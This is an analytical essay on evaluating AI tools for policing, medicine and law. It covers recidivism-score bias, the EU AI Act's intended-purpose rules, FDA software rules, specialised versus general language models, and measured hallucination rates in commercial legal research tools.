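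Even when good tests existed, police forces did not always run them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. Among other failings, the force had never tried to check whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. A police force usually buys a tool from the company that built it, so assuring the tool's safety is separate work from building it, though Relins and Birks write as though the two were nearly the same.

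Recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, have a different weakness. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica examined one such score, COMPAS, using records from a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

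Both could be right, as Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Suppose that in each of two groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends and 30% of the second, the tool also flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group and 17% in the second. No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while they reoffend at different rates, unless the tool makes no errors. Testing can reveal this conflict, but someone still has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

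The labels are also doubtful. Courts and police record arrests and charges, which depend on where officers patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed this in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers back to neighbourhoods they already policed heavily, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The claim by Relins and Birks that with narrow AI "what it meant to be right was never in question" is false for recidivism and crime prediction, where developers settled the question by using the data they had.

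Some of these tools weren't even very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions did about as well, as did people recruited online who had no training in criminal justice.

This record counts against the idea that a narrow task makes a tool safe. It supports the weaker claim that a narrow task makes failures easier to find, since independent testers, including journalists and a federal agency, measured these error rates. But they did most of this testing after police forces and courts had begun using such tools.

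### Rules about the model or rules about the use

Relins and Birks make four recommendations. Police guidance should distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI, and forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever they have the data and expertise to build one. Forces should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks and gathered enough evidence. An independent regulator should decide when the evidence is sufficient, require new tests when a model changes, and suspend a use if the evidence for it no longer holds.

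Under the first recommendation, a combined system counts as general if a general-purpose model performs any step. Suppose a language model reads incident reports and fills in a form, and a conventional classifier turns the form into a risk score. If the language model misreads "not armed" as "armed", the classifier will score the wrong facts even if it works correctly. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this error, so the rule is sensible as advice about what to test.

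It is too broad a way to decide what forces may use. A product might use a general-purpose model only to copy vehicle registration numbers out of witness statements. It would take one kind of document and return a registration number or nothing. A force could run it on 3,000 closed cases, compare the results with the numbers two clerks had recorded, and apply the 3/*n* calculation as it would for a face matcher. Relins and Birks would put this product in the same category as a chatbot that advises detectives on whom to suspect.

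Testers can also measure some kinds of bias in general-purpose models. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and text with the same meaning in standard American English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and more often recommended convicting them in hypothetical trials. A force could do something similar by changing only the suspect's ethnicity in a thousand reports and comparing how the model ranks their urgency. This test works well for bounded outputs such as rankings and categories, but it wouldn't catch every slanted phrase in free text.

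Relins and Birks partly concede the point. They write that no established method exists for building up evidence before a general-purpose model goes into use, yet they call task-specific evaluation "a concrete and achievable standard" and make it the condition for ending the pause. These statements are consistent only if what is missing is work that nobody has yet done for policing. If so, a force that does that work for one task has met the objection for that task.

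Wang and colleagues agree that task-specific systems are easier to test, because they have a clear target and a defined range of inputs, and other evaluators can reproduce the results. But they draw the opposite conclusion about rules, recommending that regulators generally target the uses of AI and their consequences. Rules about a technique encourage workarounds. When the EU restricted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. Similarly, if a police rule covered only language models, a force could still buy a dubious risk score built some other way.

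Wang and colleagues accept that the same model can behave very differently after new instructions or further training. A supplier's general test results are therefore a poor substitute for tests of the finished police product.

The preference for narrow tools is mild, because Relins and Birks expect that forces will often have no suitable narrow option and ask only that they record why. Its weakness is that it has forces choose between tools by type. If a general-purpose model and a purpose-built one can both take the same 3,000-case test, the force would do better to choose by the results. Relins and Birks offer no accuracy comparison that would justify deciding in advance.

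Their argument for a pause rests on timing. Once a force has spent money, retrained staff and promised savings, it will find it hard to withdraw a tool that turns out badly. That is plausible, and the South Wales case suggests that forces don't always test first. But a pause would also delay the time savings that well-tested transcription or form-filling tools might bring. Running tools on closed cases would produce much of the missing evidence without affecting anyone's case. Forces would also need a supervised trial to see how officers behave when they are tired and trust the tool. Lifting the pause for each use as soon as there is enough evidence for it would keep most of the protection and delay useful tools less.

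### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't bind British police forces, but it is the most developed example of regulation by use. It depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider (roughly, the maker) specifies in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The same article defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so under the Act nobody can assess how well a system performs without first specifying what it is for.

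Intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists tools that help police judge the reliability of evidence as high-risk, whatever model they contain. It also lists software that picks faces out of a crowd, but not software that only confirms an employee's identity, even if both use the same matching method. The Commission's overview of the Act includes individual crime prediction and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places among the banned uses. The first ban applies only to predictions based entirely on profiling or personality traits, and the second has exceptions for certain serious cases.

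General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recounts that lawmakers had built the Act around systems in particular contexts, and added a parallel set of rules when ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. CERRE criticises these rules for sorting models by the computing used to train them, which is a poor guide to how people will use them. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties are separate from those for high-risk systems. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a model and a system built on it can have different makers, and that duties may apply at both levels.

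In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Steptoe points out that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most banned practices, including some crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
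| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses, including policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A police force could therefore keep using an older high-risk system without meeting the new requirements until August 2030, unless the system's maker significantly changed its design. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Agreeing on how to test AI has been slow even for systems with a defined purpose.

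### When a user changes the purpose

Relins and Birks worry that people can put a chatbot to a new use just by writing a prompt. But under *Article 25* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A police force that set up an office chatbot to assess the reliability of evidence would itself have to manage the risks, document the system and show that it met the requirements.

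The chatbot's original maker would normally have to help by supplying technical documents, details of known failures and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A force that ignored the statement would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needed to fulfil them, which should discourage forces from casually reusing chatbots.

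The rule is harder to apply when nobody decides on a new purpose. An officer who pastes two conflicting statements into a chatbot and asks which is more credible has created a high-risk use in practice, but the force may never have approved or heard of it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to discern. Bertuzzi's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025) reports that some makers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their policies.

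The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would make that harder. According to the law firm Freshfields, a maker could not avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. It would have to describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The draft would also treat linked systems as one if they served a high-risk purpose together. This resembles Relins and Birks's rule about combined systems, but it depends on the purpose of the whole system rather than the type of model in one part.

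EU law sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, and it also distinguishes between types of model for inspection. The July 2026 regulation introduced codes that organisations inspecting certain high-risk systems must use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. Systems built on general-purpose models have one code, other machine-learning systems have another, and agents have a third. Lawmakers evidently accepted that testing these systems requires different skills, but they did not base rules about what anyone may use on the type of model.

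### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, having a person in charge does not take a system out of that category. Oversight must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build them into the product or specify steps for the customer to take.

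The most specific requirement is for remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's text, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check might have prevented an arrest like the one in Detroit. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration or border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the organisations most likely to act on a false match may be exempt.

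Article 14 doesn't distinguish between systems that produce scores and systems that produce prose. A system that writes intelligence assessments must allow its overseers to interpret and override the output, just as a face matcher must, but the article doesn't require that they be able to check it in less time than it would take to write. It is difficult to prove that oversight works in either case, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do so. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but would have to study people at work to find out whether they press it when they should.

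### US medical-device rules

American law similarly regulates medical software according to its intended use. A program is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from labels, advertising and other statements. The agency then reviews the product for the stated use. Before authorising IDx-DR in 2018, the FDA examined a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The program correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. Those figures were meaningful because the maker had specified the patients, the images and the question in advance.

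US law also covers changes to a model. Since the end of 2022, makers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. A maker that follows the approved plan can update the product without a new application. This partly answers Relins and Birks's concern that approval of one version is no evidence about the next, though it suits products whose makers can predict the changes.

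Unlike the EU, the United States sometimes exempts software because a professional can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. The exemption depends on a person being able to review a written recommendation without repeating the analysis, which Relins and Birks doubt is possible.

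Regulating products by their intended use leaves a gap for general-purpose chatbots. A company can sell a chatbot as a general assistant and state that it is not for diagnosis. Under FDA regulations amended in 2021, the company's knowledge that doctors use it for diagnosis anyway is not enough on its own to make diagnosis an intended use. The company may therefore never have to show how well the chatbot diagnoses anything, even if doctors consult it every day, while a smaller company that sells a program to detect one eye disease has to run a clinical study.

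## Specialised models and the general models that overtook them

A task-bounded product can contain almost any model, so whoever builds or buys one still has to choose a model. For a hospital or a bank, a model trained on medicine or finance seems the natural choice. The evidence on that choice concerns how specialised the model is, regardless of the product around it or the authority people give it.

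### The case for specialising

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop aiming for general intelligence and instead build systems that learn particular tasks quickly and do them better than people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper.

Part of the argument for specialised models comes from biology. A species that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them, because a trait that helps in one place often does harm in another. The analogy is loose because developers can enlarge a model when it has more to learn, but an animal can't grow a bigger brain when its habitat changes.

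A stronger argument is that resources are finite, so a developer who spends a whole computing budget on one task can give it more than a developer who divides the same budget among a hundred. According to *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026), this requires that the two models have the same capacity and that the subjects they learn be largely independent of each other.

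Those conditions often don't hold. Suppose a general model divides its training equally among 100 tasks, including the specialist's, and a fifth of what it learns from the other 99 also helps with the specialist's task. That task then benefits from 1% + 0.2 × 99% = 20.8% of the training. If the general model's training budget is ten times the specialist's, the task gets about twice as much useful training as the specialist gives it. These numbers are invented, but leading general models have very large budgets because millions of customers share the cost.

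Tasks can also interfere with one another. Training adjusts the same internal numbers for every task, so if one task needs a number to rise and another needs it to fall, the model may do worse at both. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models, like the translation system that Drexler cited, avoid it by specialising internally, but a customer still needs only one model.

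### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s. One of them concerns programs that learn to answer yes or no from examples. Suppose a program has seen the correct answers for 100 patients and must predict the answer for the next. For every possible set of answers in which the next is yes, there is another with the same first 100 answers in which it is no. If all sets are equally likely, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method therefore scores 50% on cases it hasn't seen.

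No method can therefore be the best at everything, and a method does well only if its assumptions suit the problem. But a specialised method also averages 50%, as does tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that all possible sets of answers are equally likely, and in medicine they are not, because patients with similar test results often have similar diseases.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this difference by how far data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a random string of *n* bits,

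P(*K*(*x*) ≤ *n* − *k*) ≤ 2^(1 − *k*)

so the chance of saving even 20 bits is at most 2^(−19), or about one in 524,000. Real datasets compress far more than that because they contain patterns, and many of the patterns are simple. A method that prefers simple explanations can therefore work in fields that have little else in common.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data. This shows that assumptions suited to one field can be useful in another, though not that a photograph network is the best way to predict flight delays. So whether a specialist beats a generalist at a given job has to be measured.

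### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

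People often cite Sutton's essay in support of general-purpose models, but it is about how developers build a system, not how many jobs the system can do. The 1997 chess program, for example, could only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson on these grounds. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein model, but think the model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The distinction is sound, though it removes one common reason for specialising, which is to give a system the knowledge of human experts.

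### Finance and medicine in 2023

BloombergGPT was the best-known attempt to build a large language model for one industry. The financial data company Bloomberg trained it from scratch on financial and general text, and it had 50 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), BloombergGPT outperformed the general models GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM on financial tasks overall, although BLOOM was more than three times its size.

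Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4 and of small models that other researchers had trained for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
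| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about company figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on everything except finding names, and its largest lead was on questions that required calculation. Li and colleagues think GPT-4's larger size may explain its advantage. Bloomberg's financial text may still have helped, but not enough to make up for the other differences between the two models.

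The small models beat BloombergGPT on all four tasks and GPT-4 on two. Their weakness is clearest in finding names, where the winning model was trained on very similar agreements. The same type of model, trained on general news, scored 17.2.

In medicine, Google made Med-PaLM 2 by further training its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model.

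Their method, Medprompt, finds the five practice questions most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. It leaves out any reasoning that reached a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most common answer. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples of its own reasoning and 83.8% with examples written by clinicians, as Sutton would probably expect.

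Medprompt still used medical material, in the form of practice questions with known answers. But the specialisation had moved from the model to the software around it, and developers could reuse the method for other subjects. Nori and colleagues applied it to law, accounting, nursing and other exams, with a similar average improvement.

### Medical models since 2025

Newer tests are harder than licensing exams and cover much newer models. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from online medical communities where verified doctors had given advice. Each case has a marking scheme based on that advice, which gives points for things a good answer should include and deducts points for errors. Suppose a case offers 10, 6 and 4 points and has a penalty of 8. An answer that earns the first two but incurs the penalty scores (16 − 8)/20, or 40%.

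Of the 38 models tested, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, ahead of Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%, so Yan and colleagues' claim that general models consistently outperform medical ones is too strong. An OpenAI model also did the marking, and its scores agreed only moderately with doctors' scores.

Yan and colleagues attributed few of the worst answers from leading models to missing knowledge, which suggests why training on more medical text might not help. In 35% to 48% of those answers, the model failed to apply medical knowledge to the particular patient, for example by overlooking another illness. A model can learn to weigh several facts at once from many kinds of text, including text unrelated to medicine.

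Rankings like this mix the effect of medical training with differences in size and age. A cleaner test compares a medical model with the general model its developers started from. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, made this comparison using 534 French medical exam questions on the strengths and flaws of published studies. Google's MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, chose exactly the right options for 28% of the questions, and Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, scored 27%. A second pair also showed no significant difference. In a third, medical training significantly lowered the score, from 19% to 13%.

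Medical training did seem to help MedGemma in another test. *HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models about 60 open-ended questions on HIV care, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 5. MedGemma scored 3.87 for reasoning, and Gemma 3 scored 3.51. But two medical models with 70 billion parameters scored 3.45 and 3.40, below the 3.68 of a general model of the same size, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 4.03. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow set of texts can make a model forget broader skills. They also note that many developers tune medical models for multiple-choice exam questions, which aren't how doctors ask for advice.

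A comparison from September 2026 supports that last explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models 3,076 medical questions, first in multiple-choice form. MedGemma 27B answered 84.7% correctly, ahead of two general models with 400 billion and 675 billion parameters. They then hid the choices on the 2,576 questions where this was possible. All 12 models in this part of the study did worse, and the two versions of MedGemma lost the most. MedGemma 27B fell from about 86% to 49%, behind both of the general models it had beaten.

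The pattern did not hold on every question set. On MedBullets, the newest, the smaller MedGemma's loss was close to average. Even so, a hospital that chose between these models by exam scores could pick the wrong one for doctors who type open questions.

General models have also become better at medicine without becoming larger. Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, scored 91.9% on MedQA, higher than Med-PaLM 2 did three years earlier.

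### From purpose-built provers to general agents

In mathematics, specialised systems led until recently. Google DeepMind tried two on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof had learned by trial and reward to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some. In 2025 a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, solved five of the six problems from the ordinary English text, within the contest's time limit.

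By the end of 2026 general models were producing new mathematics. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems a number can break down in several. A structure called the class group measures how far such a system departs from this rule. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for every odd prime, a certain part of this group would have an average size of 2 across a large family of these systems. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971 but could not prove it for 5.

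In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a 191-page proof for 5. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, teams of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. One of the agent systems, Cogentic, also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which confirmed them. The previous month, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced without any mathematician's involvement. According to 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026), their subjects included factoring, game theory and graph theory.

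AlphaGeometry 2 could not have attempted any of these problems. But nobody obtained the proofs by typing a question into a chatbot. Google had built the agent systems for research, and Lean is a specialised tool for checking formal reasoning. The results show that a model doesn't have to be confined to mathematics to do it at the highest level. They don't show that breadth alone is enough, because developers also train models like Gemini on a great deal of mathematics.

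### Proteins and weather

Specialised models have a much stronger record where the data are not text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example of successful specialisation.

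AlphaFold 2 first collects the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. The model combines these clues with geometric constraints and outputs a position for each atom. Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method in an international blind test had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

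GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, has had similar success in weather forecasting. It learned from 39 years of global atmospheric records. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. In 2023 Lam and colleagues compared it with the leading conventional forecast, which a supercomputer calculates from the laws of physics. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a forecast in less than a minute on one machine.

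A language model could not have learned either job by reading more text, because the necessary information is in measurements that nobody writes out in prose. Both fields also had large, well-organised datasets and a clear way to score predictions against later observations. The rivals these models beat were physical simulations and other specialised programs, so their success doesn't contradict the results from medicine and finance.

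Even here, the successful models have become broader within their fields. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA and drug molecules, and its developers removed some of the geometry they had built into the earlier version. That fits the distinction Goldfeder and colleagues draw, since the model stayed specialised in molecules but relied less on human knowledge about them.

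### What small models save

A small model can be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate. It costs less to run and can work on a hospital's own computers, so the hospital doesn't have to send patients' records elsewhere. Further training can help a small model keep up with larger ones, as MedGemma 27B did on multiple-choice questions.

But a small model doesn't have to be a specialised one. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the cost of each multiple-choice run. The cheap general model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32 per thousand correct answers and GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, cost $3.29, although their accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, cost $7.69. That price is weak evidence about medical models in general, because MedGemma ran through a different supplier and a hospital using its own machines would pay a different amount. Still,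 a buyer can't assume that a model with fewer parameters will cost less to run.

Building a specialised model also costs money before it saves any. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $2.62 more than DeepSeek V4 Flash per thousand questions, counting both right and wrong answers. If a hospital spent $50,000 on training and testing a small model as cheap to run as DeepSeek's, it would need to ask about 19 million questions to recover the money by not using Luna. A bank that classifies every headline from every news agency might ask that many, but a clinic whose doctors ask a few hundred a day would not.

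### A model for one engineering problem

Mini-Enedina, a model built by Leitão Filho and colleagues, is about as specialised as a model can be. It analyses rotating shafts that transmit power in machines, using a standard theory of how beams bend. It has 37.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as BloombergGPT. The researchers generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, solved them with conventional software, and trained the model only on problems whose solutions passed several checks.

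Mini-Enedina's answers to 6,000 new problems of the same kind all passed automated checks of their structure and numbers. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next piece of text, was 1.08, where 1 would mean complete certainty. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because much of each answer is standard program code, which is easy to predict. On the longest problems, which concern metal fatigue, however, the model ended its answers in the right place only 85% of the time.

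The argument for such a model is that it should be safe as well as accurate. Leitão Filho and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying each subject's share of questions by the error rate and the damage an error would do, then adding up the results. A model that refuses every question outside its subject adds no harm from those questions. Mini-Enedina instead produced repetitive, incoherent text when the researchers asked it about history, literature or general physics. They regard this as safer than a fluent wrong answer because the user can see at once that the model has failed.

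That is reasonable for a question about literature, which no engineer would ask it. A question that looks familiar would be more dangerous, such as one about a shaft made of a material the theory doesn't cover. The model might give a plausible but wrong answer, and the researchers report no test of such cases. A fixed form that accepts only certain materials and dimensions would be a better safeguard than relying on the model to fail visibly.

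The study also doesn't show whether the model needed to be so narrow. The researchers didn't train a general model on the same 60,000 problems for comparison, and no engineer assessed the answers. The software that generated the training data can already solve these problems, so a general model could read an engineer's description, pass the dimensions to that software and return its result. The calculation itself would then not depend on a language model.

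### When each approach wins

A general model is usually the better starting point when the work consists of reading, reasoning and writing, and when requests vary. Much of the knowledge this work needs is spread across many subjects, and a general model's developers can spend more on training than any one industry could. Further training on the field may still help, as it did for MedGemma on HIV, but a buyer should compare the specialised model with the general model it was built from, not only with last year's general models.

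A task-specific model has the advantage when the inputs are measurements, such as atmospheric pressure or protein sequences, and there are many examples with known answers. It can also do better on text if the output is simple and the kind of input stays the same, as with the commodity headlines. The buyer then has to watch for changes in the inputs, because a model trained on one kind of document may be almost useless on another.

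Many jobs include both kinds of work. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that a general model could pass each request to a specialised model where one exists, much like the coordinating service in Drexler's proposal. A chemist could then describe a problem in ordinary language and get a structure from AlphaFold.

For language tasks, any advantage from specialising may also be short-lived. BloombergGPT lost its lead within months, and a company that trains its own model has to repeat the work whenever a better general model appears. The company can check cheaply whether a general model has overtaken its own by testing each new release on a private set of its own questions.

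## Legal research tools compared with general models

A company can also keep the model general and limit the product around it, as many makers of legal research tools do. The best-known tools come from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States. Comparing their tools with an ordinary chatbot helps show how much the narrower product adds, a question also disputed for the reference tools doctors use.

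### Finding, citing and checking the law

Suppose a worker in Ohio has a disability that makes commuting difficult and asks whether the employer must accommodate it. A lawyer first has to find the governing law, here a federal statute and the decisions of the appeals court that covers Ohio. The lawyer then has to cite those decisions for their holdings, the points of law the court decided, rather than for arguments it only described or rejected. Finally, the lawyer has to check that each decision still stands, because a later court may have overruled it.

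A legal database helps with every step of legal research by offering search software, the full text of decisions, and a citator, which records how later courts have treated each decision. Westlaw's citator puts a red flag on a decision that is no longer good law on at least one point.

A language model that answers without retrieving documents may describe a famous case correctly, but when asked about an obscure point, it can produce a realistic citation to a decision that doesn't exist. Vendors presented retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as the solution, because the model then answers from documents that the software has found. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its product did not make up facts.

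### Testing the vendors' claims

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not choose them according to the answers. Eighty were general legal questions, and 70 depended on a particular court or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake that a good answer would correct.

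In spring 2024 the researchers asked the questions of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practical guidance written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, without giving it a database to search.

The researchers read every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without citations. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established this. The same answer is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing.

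| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, a higher rate than any of the three legal tools. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with roughly 45% for each of the two Thomson Reuters tools. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers those two tools did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

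Answer length explains part of the difference in hallucination rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, the share containing a hallucination would have risen from 17% to about 26% (1 − 0.83^(350/219)).

Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closest to measuring what the database added. The gap was ten percentage points, which on 202 questions is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test conditions also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because it could not search and the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

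### Real cases cited for the wrong point

The legal tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could work out one or more likely causes for each hallucination.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
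| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Legal searches often fail because documents with similar wording can concern different areas of law. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. To search well, the tool would first have had to identify the legal issue.

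A source can also match the question closely and still be the wrong one to follow. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule, as support. Text search is prone to this error because a court that abandons a rule usually discusses it at length.

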